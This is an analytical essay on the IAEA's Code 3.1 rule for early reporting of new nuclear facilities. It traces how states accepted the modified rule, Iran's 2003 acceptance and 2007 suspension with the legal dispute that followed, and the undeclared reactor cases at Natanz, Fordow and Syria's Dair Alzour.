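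The same guide describes a state that uses a clear starting point, the government's "Decision in Principle" to build a new facility. The operator then has 60 days to send preliminary information to the national safeguards authority. If the decision came on 1 March 2027, the authority might not receive the information until 30 April and would still have to forward it to the IAEA. This is hard to reconcile with "as soon as". The IAEA nevertheless presents the arrangement as an example for other states, so it probably tolerates a delay of a few weeks.

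States with an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives the IAEA wider information and access, must also declare their approved nuclear plans for the next ten years. Once such a state decides to build a plant, it stops listing the plant as a plan and provides preliminary design information instead. The agency should already know about the project by then, so a dispute over the exact decision date is less serious. Without a protocol, the notice under Code 3.1 may be the first official information the agency receives about the project.

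A company often makes the decision, but the state must report it. Governments therefore need national laws that require companies to tell them in time. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require operators to send preliminary design information to the nuclear regulator when they decide to repurpose a facility. The regulations define repurposing by changes such as a different type of plant or a larger design capacity, which helps operators recognise when the duty applies. Such laws are less useful if a small group of officials secretly decides to build a plant, because the national safeguards authority may not know about it. The state would still breach its duty to the IAEA.

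Even a notice sent on time may contain very little. In its general guidance for states, the IAEA accepts a letter with information as basic as "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each" and lists the physical location among the details that can follow later. The Board's 1992 decision included the location in the initial information, so the guidance is more lenient on the detail that matters most for satellite analysis. Not knowing a location can have serious consequences. In June 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants was.

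It is also hard to prove when a government made its decision. The evidence may be a cabinet minute or a conversation, and a state that has missed the deadline has a reason to claim a later date. Outsiders can look for budgets, contracts and public announcements, but each may have an innocent explanation, because a government might order a feasibility study or buy land years before it commits to a project. Iran and the IAEA disagreed over when Iran decided to build Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

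Item 3.1.4 makes this problem easier to manage. Once construction has started, someone must have decided to build, and the questionnaire must have been due at least 180 days earlier. If a satellite image from 1 June 2029 shows workers laying the reactor's foundations and the state has sent nothing, the agency can conclude, without knowing about the cabinet's discussions, that the questionnaire has been overdue since 3 December 2028 or earlier.

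States can still dispute when construction starts, because Code 3.1 does not specify whether clearing the site or digging a tunnel counts. A state may also claim that it began the work for a different purpose, which is more plausible for a tunnel or an industrial hall than for a reactor foundation.

### Hidden sites and proof of a breach

As the Iraqi case suggested, these deadlines do not help the agency find a plant that a state does not report. If the agency does find one, the modified rule makes the legal question much simpler. The agency needs to show that the rule applies to the state, that the site is a facility and that the state had decided to build it, but it does not have to prove that anyone intended to make a weapon. A government cannot defend itself by saying the plant was for electricity, because it must report peaceful plants too.

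Showing that the site is a facility may be the hardest part. At an operating plant, inspectors can test surface wipes for traces of uranium or plutonium. Such tests will not identify a plant that has never held nuclear material, so the agency has to rely on equipment, design documents and purchase records. An unfinished reactor usually has a distinctive structure, but a hall intended for centrifuges can look like an ordinary factory or warehouse until someone installs the machines. The agency may know exactly when construction started and still be unable to show that the state had to report it.

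## 1992 to 2003: acceptance by states and Iran's refusal until Natanz was exposed

After the Board's decision of February 1992, the 180-day rule stayed in force in each country until its government agreed in writing to replace it. Iran did not agree until February 2003, six months after news reports revealed a large underground plant at Natanz.

### Acceptance one letter at a time

The Secretariat sent governments the new wording of Code 3.1, and a government accepted it by writing back. The facility attachments needed a matching change, which meant more paperwork for countries with many plants.

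In September 1993, about eighteen months after the Board's decision, the IAEA reported that its Secretariat had written to 35 states and the European Commission. Eight of the states had agreed in writing, and two states had adopted the new wording while negotiating arrangements under recent safeguards agreements. The others had not replied, and the agency did not name them.

A government that ignored the letter kept the old deadline, just as if it had refused, and never had to give a reason. Some governments probably still had the concerns about cost and unfinished designs that they had raised in the Board. Others may have seen no urgency because they had no plans for a new plant and would have had nothing to report under either version of the rule.

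In 1994 the IAEA listed early design information among the measures "already taken", and by 1997 it counted this as part of routine safeguards work. In both cases the agency was describing what it asked of states, and Iran had not accepted the new text.

At the end of March 1996, the Secretariat also asked every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement about several kinds of inactive plant, including any that the state had built but never supplied with nuclear material. Under the 180-day rule, a state could have finished such a plant without reporting it. The IAEA had received 25 replies by the end of July.

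### Euratom's quicker route

The European Commission published an amendment to the Euratom regulation on 31 July 1993, and it took effect 15 days later. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, the amendment covered operators in all twelve countries of the European Community at once, while the IAEA was still waiting for replies to most of its letters.

The amendment governed operators' obligations to the Commission, so it did not by itself change their governments' agreements with the IAEA. The Commission told the IAEA that it supported the new Code 3.1 and would consult the member states about it.

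Euratom also set different deadlines. A British minister had criticised its proposed nine-month notice period that March. If the final text kept that period, operators had to send their information nine months before construction began, about 90 days earlier than the IAEA's first full questionnaire. The IAEA, however, also required preliminary notice at the decision to build. The EU's 2025 regulation starts earlier, at the design stage.

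### Natanz and Arak become public

Iran kept the original text for eleven years after the Board's decision. The Director General's 2003 report gives no Iranian reason for this.

In August 2002 news media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy water production plant at Arak. The following month the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's Vice President, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, whether the reports were true. Aghazadeh had just told the agency's General Conference that Iran would build 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades, and that this would require planning "well in advance", including for the fuel cycle. He gave ElBaradei some information about Iran's intentions and agreed to a visit to both sites later that year.

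The visit was due in October 2002 but did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003. Iran used the visit to declare two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time, according to the IAEA. It had nearly finished building the pilot plant and had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings. The commercial plant, also under construction, was to hold over 50,000 centrifuges. Iran said the research and design work had begun about five years earlier.

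The agency had been inspecting other Iranian plants since the mid-1970s, but it did not discover Natanz through those inspections. According to the IAEA (2003) meeting record, ElBaradei told the Board in March that the Secretariat had received information about the new plants in September 2002.

Iran told ElBaradei during the February visit that it would accept the modified Code 3.1, and it confirmed this in a letter dated 26 February, four days after the visit ended. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, ElBaradei presented the change to the Board as part of an Iranian promise of transparency. By then Iran had little to lose at Natanz by accepting it, because the agency had already seen both plants, but the new duty mattered for whatever Iran built next.

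### Was Natanz overdue under the old rule?

Under the original text, Iran could say in its defence that it did not have to provide design information until 180 days before uranium entered a facility.

This defence works for the commercial plant. Iran planned to begin installing centrifuges there in early 2005 and did not expect to bring in nuclear material soon. Even if uranium had arrived on 1 January 2005, the deadline would have been 5 July 2004, more than sixteen months after Iran declared the plant.

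It is much weaker for the pilot plant, which Iran planned to start operating in June 2003, beginning with tests of single machines. If those tests were to use uranium, the design information was due 180 days earlier, between 3 December 2002 and 1 January 2003. Iran first declared the plant on 21 February, at least 51 days after that deadline. It did not provide even preliminary design information until May, so the agency would have had no more than two months to prepare instead of six.

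If ElBaradei had visited in October as planned, Iran's declaration would have come before the deadline, but Iran would still have needed to provide the design information by December.

Iran could have replied that the first tests might not involve uranium and that the original text required information only "normally" 180 days ahead. The IAEA did not press the point. In June 2003 it listed five ways Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, and none of them concerned the late declaration of Natanz.

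Another argument against Iran is that Article 42 of its safeguards agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. A government that has almost finished a plant has drawings it could send, so on this reading 180 days was only a deadline and Iran should have sent them sooner. But Iran and the agency had agreed on 180 days in the Subsidiary Arrangements, so it would have been hard to find Iran in breach for relying on that period.

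Iran did not always wait until the deadline approached, however. In 2000 it declared a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan that was still under construction three years later. This early declaration does not make Iran's silence about the unfinished plant at Natanz illegal, but it makes that silence difficult to explain as ordinary practice under the old rule.

If Iran had accepted the modified rule in the 1990s, the design information for both plants would have been overdue by August 2002, regardless of when Iran planned to bring in uranium.

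### The reactor at Arak

Neither version of Code 3.1 covered the heavy-water production plant. But the reactor that would use its output counted as a facility and was the first major test of the new rule in Iran.

On 5 May 2003, 68 days after accepting the rule, Iran told the agency that it intended to build the IR-40, a 40-megawatt research reactor, at Arak. Construction was planned for 2004. The agency therefore learned of the reactor much earlier than the original text required.

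The notice may have been late. Iran was already building the plant that would supply the reactor's heavy water, which suggests it had decided to build the reactor some time before May. If so, the notice was probably due as soon as Iran accepted the new rule in February.

In the same letter, Iran reported the fuel plant at Esfahan, which it planned to start building that year. The standard modified text requires the full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, so even if Iran had sent it that day, it would have missed the deadline by starting work before 1 November.

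### Material that Iran had to report under either rule

The failures that the IAEA did list in June 2003 mostly concerned nuclear material. Iran had not reported its 1991 imports of natural uranium, which consisted of 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, and 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide. The supplying country confirmed the transfers only after the agency had asked about them repeatedly.

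Iran argued that it had no duty to report the import because the total was less than one effective kilogram. The total was in fact about 0.13 effective kilograms, since the compounds contained about 1,300 kilograms of uranium and the conversion factor for natural uranium is 0.0001.

But Iran had misapplied the threshold, which covers only advance notice. Article 95 of its agreement requires a state to tell the agency before importing more than one effective kilogram. The state must still report a smaller import if the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, as this was.

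Iran had also used some of the material without telling the agency. It converted most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000, although neither its power reactors nor its planned heavy-water reactor needed metal fuel. It used dioxide to test chemical processes for the Esfahan conversion plant and irradiated small amounts in the Tehran research reactor. When inspectors weighed the hexafluoride cylinders, one was lighter than declared. Iran said 1.9 kilograms had leaked through faulty valves.

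Some of these failures involved design information, but they were breaches even without the modified rule. Iran had not declared the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where it stored most of the imported uranium and had made the metal. Nuclear material was already there, so the original deadline had passed years before. Iran had also failed to update the design information for two declared plants after using the undeclared uranium in them.

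The agency was also investigating whether Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran said it had developed them using simulations and tests without nuclear material. The Secretariat wanted to know how Iran could have reached the point of building Natanz that way. It asked to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium, at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran.

Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts at the workshop, which it had no duty to declare. It initially refused the visit, saying that such visits and sampling were required only under an Additional Protocol. It let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but had not agreed to sampling by early June.

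In a June statement (IAEA, 2003), the Board's chairwoman said the Board shared ElBaradei's concern at the number of Iran's past failures. In a September resolution on Iran, the Board recalled the failures to report "material, facilities and activities", according to the IAEA.

### Declaring plans before there is a decision

The modified rule gave the agency no information about a facility until a state had decided to build it, and little access to places like the Kalaye workshop. The Additional Protocol dealt with both problems. The Board approved the protocol's model text on 15 May 1997, after a committee of 61 states and two intergovernmental organisations had worked on it for about nine months. The Director General then invited states to conclude their own protocols.

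Article 2.a.(x) of the model text requires states to declare approved ten-year plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle, including planned research, so a declaration can mention a plant that no one has yet decided to build. The article is meant to capture information like Aghazadeh's announcement of a twenty-year power programme, although he made it in a speech and Iran had no protocol at the time.

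The declaration is also less specific than a notice under Code 3.1. A state might report plans to develop enrichment without giving a site, capacity or construction date. The state can also say that a proposal is still awaiting approval. Neither the declaration nor the notice would have revealed Natanz if Iran had chosen to leave it out.

The protocol's rules on access are more useful against an omission. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, these rules cover the whole site of a declared facility, places that manufacture certain equipment, and other locations in the state. With a protocol in force, the agency would have had a legal basis for asking to visit Kalaye instead of relying on Iran's promises of transparency.

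States were cautious about accepting these powers. According to the researcher Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany at first resisted stronger safeguards, partly for economic reasons, but changed its position after US President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl.

By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted a protocol. Among NPT members with more than one nuclear facility, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico had not. Iran had come close to joining in 2003. The IAEA reported that by the end of that year Iran had agreed to apply the protocol's measures until the protocol formally entered into force.

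### States with very little nuclear material

The small quantities protocol suspends most inspection procedures, but its revised text keeps the duty to report a decision to build a nuclear facility. As with Code 3.1, the revised text did not automatically replace the protocols that states already had. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) shows that the change was still gradual. In 2015, one new safeguards agreement entered into force with a protocol based on the revised text, and one state amended its existing protocol. Three other protocols were rescinded, which brought the suspended procedures back into effect.

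## 2007 to 2010: Iran's suspension of the rule and the dispute over its legality

In February 2003 Iran accepted that it had to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the 180-day rule. The agency replied that Iran could not change the deadline alone, and governments, the agency's lawyers and outside scholars then argued over whether Iran had broken any legal obligation.

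### The notice of March 2007

In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and its heavy-water projects, but Iran continued both. On 24 March 2007 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1747, which blocked Iranian arms exports and froze the assets of 28 people and organisations. The next day a government spokesman, Gholamhossein Elham, said on state television that the cabinet had decided to suspend "code 1-3", evidently meaning Code 3.1. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*, the suspension was to last until the Council returned Iran's case to the IAEA.

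An Iranian statement of 28 March, reproduced in Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007), also presented the decision as a reaction to resolution 1747. It claimed that the NPT requires only six months' notice, but the NPT sets no deadline for design information. The 180-day deadline came from Iran's 1976 Subsidiary Arrangements, the same kind of document that contained the rule Iran was now rejecting.

In a letter of 29 March, Iran gave the IAEA a different reason, that parliament had not ratified the modified code Iran had accepted in 2003. Iran announced that it was suspending the code and returning to the 1976 text. The next day, the agency asked Iran to reconsider.

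Iran's two reasons do not fit together well. If the rule needed parliament's approval and never received it, Iran had nothing to suspend, whatever the Security Council did. The order of events suggests that the sanctions prompted the decision and that the lack of parliamentary approval was the legal justification.

### No early notice of Darkhovin

Iranian officials had said publicly that the government had decided to build a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, so preliminary design information was already due under the modified rule. The IAEA asked for the information in December 2007 and reported in November 2008 that it had still not received any (IAEA, 2008). In October 2008, it had also asked Iran again to reconsider its suspension of the rule.

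Iran supplied the design information on 22 September 2009, a day after the date of its letter disclosing the Fordow enrichment plant. The design was for a 360-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, with construction due to start in 2011 and commissioning in 2015. Iran said it was sending the information because it wished to co-operate, not because it had a legal duty.

Iran's letter was very early under the 180-day rule. If the first fuel had arrived on 1 January 2015, the deadline would have been 5 July 2014, almost five years after the letter. Under the modified rule, the letter was probably at least 21 months late, because in December 2007 the agency already knew enough about the project to ask for the design.

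In November 2009 the IAEA told the Board that the lack of early notice gave the agency less time to plan safeguards and made it less confident that Iran was not building other plants. The loss of confidence was more serious, because the agency had just learned of Fordow, which was already at an advanced stage of construction. Having less time to plan mattered little at Darkhovin, where construction was more than a year away.

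### Refused visits to Arak

Iran also relied on the 1976 text to keep inspectors away from the IR-40, the heavy-water research reactor it was building at Arak. In a letter of 13 April 2007, it argued that a visit was not justified so long before the reactor would receive nuclear material. It also failed to update the reactor's design information.

The reactor was to have large hot cells suitable for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. While Iran refused access, the agency had to follow the work on these cells through satellite images, which showed that construction was continuing but not what was inside the buildings.

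Iran let inspectors in at times during this period. It allowed a visit on 30 July 2007, and the work plan that Iran and the IAEA agreed that August lists both this visit and Iran's acceptance of five more inspectors. Inspectors returned on 13 May 2008, according to the IAEA (2008). Iran then refused access again, and several governments complained about this at a Board meeting in 2009, according to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (*Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293*, 2009). By 7 November 2009 inspectors were back at the site. In practice Iran treated these visits as a concession it could grant or withhold, while the agency considered them its right.

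The agency had the better argument. Code 3.1 governs when a state must submit design information, and Iran had already submitted it for the Arak reactor. Article 48 of Iran's safeguards agreement gives the agency the right to verify that information even early in construction, long before any nuclear material arrives. Even if Iran had been free to return to the 180-day rule, that would not have entitled it to keep inspectors out of Arak.

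The one reasonable objection Iran could have made was to a visit solely to check whether it had suspended its heavy-water work, as the Security Council had demanded. Article 48 allows verification only for the purposes listed in Article 46, which are about designing and applying safeguards. The agency's Legal Adviser told the Board in March 2009 that visits to Arak helped the agency report on the suspension, but also gave a reason that fit Article 46, which was that inspectors needed to make sure nobody was building into the reactor a way to divert material.

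### Whether Iran could revert alone

On Code 3.1 itself, the agency relied on Article 39, which appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Its argument has four steps:

1. Iran and the agency can change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement", without amending the safeguards agreement.
2. They did this in February 2003, when Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 by letter.
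3. The safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending part of the arrangements.
4. Iran's letter of March 2007 could therefore only propose a change. The agency did not agree to it, so the 2003 text stayed in force.

A September 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk compared Iran to a customer who wants to leave a mobile phone contract before it expires. Both parties have to agree to end such a contract, and the IAEA never agreed. This is consistent with the agency's model Subsidiary Arrangements, which have a clause under which the two sides amend them by exchange of notes. Iran's own arrangements are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain the same clause.

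Iran's argument about parliament has some basis in the safeguards agreement. Under Article 24, an amendment enters into force in the same way as the agreement itself, which under Article 25 depended on Iran's constitutional requirements. Iran could argue that the new deadline was in effect an amendment, because it added years to the period in which Iran had to report on a plant. But Article 42 already required design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. A date during the planning of a plant fits that wording, so the two sides could set it in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Article 39 is meant to allow such changes without a new ratification.

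Another problem with the argument is that Iran's parliament had never ratified the 1976 arrangements either, as James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out. If parliament's approval were necessary, the 180-day rule would be as invalid as its replacement, and Iran would be left with the duty to report "as early as possible" and no fixed date to rely on.

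Iran later stressed more strongly its claim that it had applied the rule voluntarily. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 5 March 2014* (2014) describes Iran's application of the rule from 2003 as voluntary and attributes the suspension to "illegal" Security Council resolutions. In June 2024 Iran still listed the modified code among its voluntary measures, according to IRNA (2024), the Iranian state news agency.

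The IAEA could not impose the modified code, so Iran accepted it voluntarily. But states also join treaties voluntarily, so this does not show that Iran could withdraw at will. The Additional Protocol better fits the description of a commitment Iran could drop at will, because Iran had agreed to apply it before it entered into force. By early 2006 Iran had stopped supplying the information it used to give under the protocol, and the agency could only urge it to ratify. People sometimes confused the two commitments because Iran made them in the same period. Acton stressed that they are separate, and that the modified code derives from the safeguards agreement that Iran's parliament ratified in the 1970s.

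### The Legal Adviser's statement of March 2009

At the Board's March 2009 meeting, France asked the agency's Legal Office for its view of Iran's conduct. The Legal Adviser, Johan Rautenbach, gave different answers on three points:

| Iran's conduct | Subsidiary Arrangements | Safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No updated design information for Arak | Inconsistent | Difficult to call a breach |
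| No design information for Darkhovin | Inconsistent | Difficult to call a breach |
| Refusal of verification visits to Arak | Not the source of the duty | Inconsistent |

He doubted the first two rows for two reasons. First, Article 42 is broadly worded, and for decades the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it. Second, many other states also had no duty to give notice when they decided to build. More than 60 had small quantities protocols based on the old text, and 27 parties to the NPT had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

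In the IAEA statement, Rautenbach questioned only whether reporting on the old timetable "in itself" breached the safeguards agreement. He did not suggest that Iran was free to use that timetable. The comparison with other states supports only the point that a safeguards system can work under the old rule. None of those states is described as having accepted the new deadline and then withdrawn from it.

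Rautenbach's reasoning also has a gap. When he summarised Article 42, he quoted the requirement to provide information "as early as possible" but not the words just before it, which say that the time limits for new facilities "shall be specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". From 2003 the specified limit was the decision to build. A state that ignores a time limit set in the way Article 42 prescribes has arguably broken Article 42 too. Rautenbach may have had an answer, but he did not give one in the statement.

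The United States wanted a firmer conclusion. According to WikiLeaks' *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA93* (2009), its ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the Board that Iran's conduct was "an apparent breach of Safeguards", and American diplomats thought Rautenbach was trying to play down the implications for a finding of non-compliance. But the journalist Gareth Porter, in an article reposted by Mercille in *Iran nuclear program* (2009), used the same passage to argue that Iran had a legal case that it was complying with its safeguards agreement.

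The Secretariat did not change its written position because of Fordow. In November 2009 it again called Iran's late reporting inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, without calling it a breach of the safeguards agreement. US diplomats recorded in a cable published by WikiLeaks, *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA538* (2009), that many governments on the Board repeated this wording. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, instead emphasised the difference between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building steps.

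### Acton and Joyner

After Fordow was disclosed, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replied that Iran had been bound by the modified code since February 2003 and could not leave it without the agency's consent. If Iran had started building before March 2007, as the United States claimed, it had broken the rule even by Iran's own account of when the rule applied.

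Acton also used Iran's own practice to answer the argument about parliament. As the enrichment plant at Natanz grew, Iran accepted stronger safeguards there. He said these required changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements, yet Iran did not ask parliament to ratify them. In one example from the IAEA's reports, Iran agreed on 22 March 2007, a week before its suspension letter, to a new inspection approach at Natanz that included unannounced visits. The example is imperfect because Iran and the IAEA were still negotiating the plant's facility attachment that summer. But their work plan set a target of finishing it by the end of September and did not mention a vote in parliament.

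Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, made the most developed case for Iran. Joyner (2010), in *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, accepted that one party normally cannot suspend a treaty alone, but questioned whether the Subsidiary Arrangements were a treaty, or legally binding at all.

Joyner judged whether the Subsidiary Arrangements were binding by what the parties had intended. He noted that international lawyers often use the word "arrangements" for non-binding accords, such as the Basel standards on banking supervision. The safeguards agreement sets out in detail how it enters into force and how the parties can amend it, including the need for domestic approval, but it has no comparable procedure for the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve international treaties and agreements, so Joyner inferred that Iranian negotiators would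 have insisted on a vote if they had thought the arrangements were binding.

If he was right, Iran's only legal duty was to provide the design "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. Fordow had received neither material nor centrifuges by September 2009, so on this view Iran had reported it in time.

Joyner's argument is more coherent than Iran's, but Iran could not consistently make both. Iran maintained that the 2003 change needed ratification and that the 1976 text still applied. Joyner argues that neither text had legal force, so the change needed no ratification.

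The constitutional point is Joyner's best evidence, but it concerns only one side. His test depends on what both parties intended, and he concluded only that "at least" Iran probably did not intend the arrangements to be binding. The IAEA clearly regarded them as binding.

The text of the safeguards agreement also counts against him. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, replied that the arrangements are "part and parcel" of the agreement, which would not be meaningful without them. The agreement refers to them repeatedly and provides for them to "enter into force", a phrase not usually used for guidelines. But Persbo, a lawyer who then worked on arms control verification, thought it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement with the agency.

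Articles 42 and 76 also strengthen his reply. Joyner, like Rautenbach, quoted only the second half of the sentence in Article 42 and left out the part that assigns the time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements. If those limits had no legal force, the omitted part would have no effect. Under Article 76, inspectors on routine visits may enter only the strategic points that the Subsidiary Arrangements specify. Iran depended on that limit to keep inspectors out of other rooms and buildings. It would have been strange for Iran to accept a document that restricted the agency but placed no obligation on Iran.

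Joyner added that outsiders could not settle the matter, because the parties had not published the arrangements or the letters of 1976, 2003 and 2007. Those documents might reveal a condition that Iran attached to its acceptance in 2003. Unless they do, Acton's conclusion that the modified rule still applied to Iran after March 2007 is the stronger one. It is less clear whether breaking the rule also meant breaking the safeguards agreement.

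### What resolution 1929 added

In June 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified Code 3.1. The IAEA Board recalled this requirement in a June 2026 resolution, which also stressed that Iran cannot suspend the agreement unilaterally.

UN members agree in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so Iran now had a second source of obligation. This obligation did not depend on whether parliament had ratified the 2003 letter or whether the Subsidiary Arrangements counted as a treaty. Even if Joyner's argument is entirely correct, from June 2010 Iran had a duty to give early notice.

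The resolution did not settle the earlier dispute, and it could not make Iran's silence about Darkhovin or Fordow unlawful after the fact. The Council treated the modified code as part of complying with the safeguards agreement, which supports the IAEA's reading and goes further than Rautenbach did. But the Council is a political body, and its wording lacks the authority of a court judgment on what Iran and the agency agreed in 2003.

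Iran also rejected the Council's resolutions as illegal, so it was unlikely to accept the new obligation. A duty imposed by a Council resolution lasts only as long as the Council keeps the resolution in force. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" mechanism for restoring earlier UN resolutions, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom later used it, as Gibson Dunn's *US Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) recounts. If the IAEA is right, the duty in the Subsidiary Arrangements does not depend on Council votes.

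### A deadline in an implementing document

Iran's suspension showed a drawback of putting the deadline in the Subsidiary Arrangements, where a state could accept it by letter. Because this process was informal, Iran could later describe the rule as provisional, and a serious scholar could doubt that it was law. Even the agency's lawyer hesitated to treat a missed deadline as a breach of the main agreement.

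A deadline written into the safeguards agreement would have removed most of these doubts, but it would have needed approval from Iran's parliament, which parliament might not have given. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol before ratifying it, so the agency had no protocol in force to invoke. With the modified code, the agency could at least cite a commitment it regarded as binding and a provision that it said barred Iran from withdrawing alone. When a state is willing to sign a letter but not to ratify a treaty, the implementing document gives inspectors the stronger legal position.

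Clearer drafting could have closed part of the gap without a new treaty. The letters in which states accepted the modified code could have specified that the new deadline was a time limit for the purposes of Article 42 and would apply until both sides agreed in writing to replace it. Iran's letter may have contained such a sentence, but neither the agency nor its Legal Adviser quoted one.

Article 22 of the agreement also allowed either side to send a dispute about it to three arbitrators if negotiation failed, and their decision would bind both. The IAEA's reports of May 2007 and November 2009 do not mention a request for arbitration. The agency would have risked losing, and a ruling that the Subsidiary Arrangements were only guidelines could have weakened the rule in every other state that had accepted it.

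Other governments had accepted the rule in the same kind of document without renouncing it. In November 2009 the IAEA described Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that was not applying the modified code. Acceptance did not guarantee compliance. In 2011 the Board found that Syria had built a reactor at Dair Alzour without providing the design information that Code 3.1 required. Iran was also continuing to enrich uranium in defiance of Security Council resolutions, which rank well above a technical annex. Moving the deadline into the treaty therefore probably would not have changed Iran's conduct, though it would have made that conduct easier to call a breach.

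## 2007 to 2011: unreported construction at Dair Alzour and Fordow

Two construction projects tested Code 3.1 while Iran and the IAEA were still arguing over which version applied. Syria built a reactor at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country, and Iran built an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Neither government notified the IAEA when it decided to build, and other states found both sites before the agency did.

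### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until March 2018 (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA first received information in April 2008 that the building had been a reactor, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). By then Syria had already cleared and levelled the site.

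The information described a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, built with North Korean help, that was not set up to produce electricity and had not yet received nuclear material. Syria replied that the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. It added that the area lacked the electricity and treated water needed for a reactor, and that the country lacked the staff.

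Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and took environmental samples that contained particles of graphite, stainless steel and chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Director General, Yukiya Amano, judged this explanation improbable because of the particles' form and distribution. But the agency could not establish the uranium's origin, and the graphite particles were too small to test whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

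The building itself provided better evidence. Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 showed that its dimensions were similar to those of North Korea's 25-megawatt (thermal) reactor at Yongbyon. Two governments supplied images of the roofless building taken shortly after the bombing. The agency identified a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a spent fuel pond, and bought a radar image to check them. A photograph from another source suggested that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape.

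Syria also said that the pumps on the river supplied a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away, but they had no connection to that plant before the bombing. They could supply the destroyed building, and another pipe led from the building back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would require. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

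Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said it was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries.

### The finding against Syria

In May 2011 Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it under its safeguards agreement and Code 3.1. According to Hibbs (2011), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, Amano first assessed American intelligence and then found public data that appeared to support it. The agency argued that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information.

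Syria argued that it did not have to provide more information about a military site. The agency answered that comprehensive safeguards agreements do not exempt military sites. It offered arrangements to protect Syria's secrets, but Syria did not accept them.

On 9 June 2011 the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that the vote was 17 to 6, with the other 12 of the 35 members voting neither for nor against, and that several states questioned the grounds for the referral. Amano's report cites Articles 42 and 43 of Syria's agreement, while the resolution (IAEA, 2011) cites Articles 41 and 42. Both also rely on Code 3.1.

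The Board found Syria in non-compliance with its agreement over a reactor that had apparently never held nuclear material. This was a firmer conclusion than the agency's Legal Adviser had reached in 2009 about Iran's late design information. In its resolution, the Board based the finding on the secret construction and the missing design information (Carnegie Endowment, 2011).

The two positions may be consistent, because Iran had claimed a right to report later, whereas Syria had submitted nothing and spent years denying that there was anything to report. Even so, the Syrian case shows that the Board could treat a missing declaration as a serious violation without waiting for evidence of diverted nuclear material.

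### What Syria's new government disclosed

Even after the finding, President Bashar al-Assad's government did not explain the site. Syria began letting inspectors visit three related locations in 2024 (EU, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new authorities cooperated much more. On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*.

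Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, visited that site and Dair Alzour in August. He said at a press conference, covered in Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, that inspectors had to break down walls and go through narrow passages to reach the hidden material. Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, which supported the agency's earlier interpretation of the pipes.

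Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the hidden site contained about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Grossi's team also inspected sites for making, storing and eventually reprocessing fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). In 2011 the agency could not assess the purpose of the three locations it suspected were linked to the reactor.

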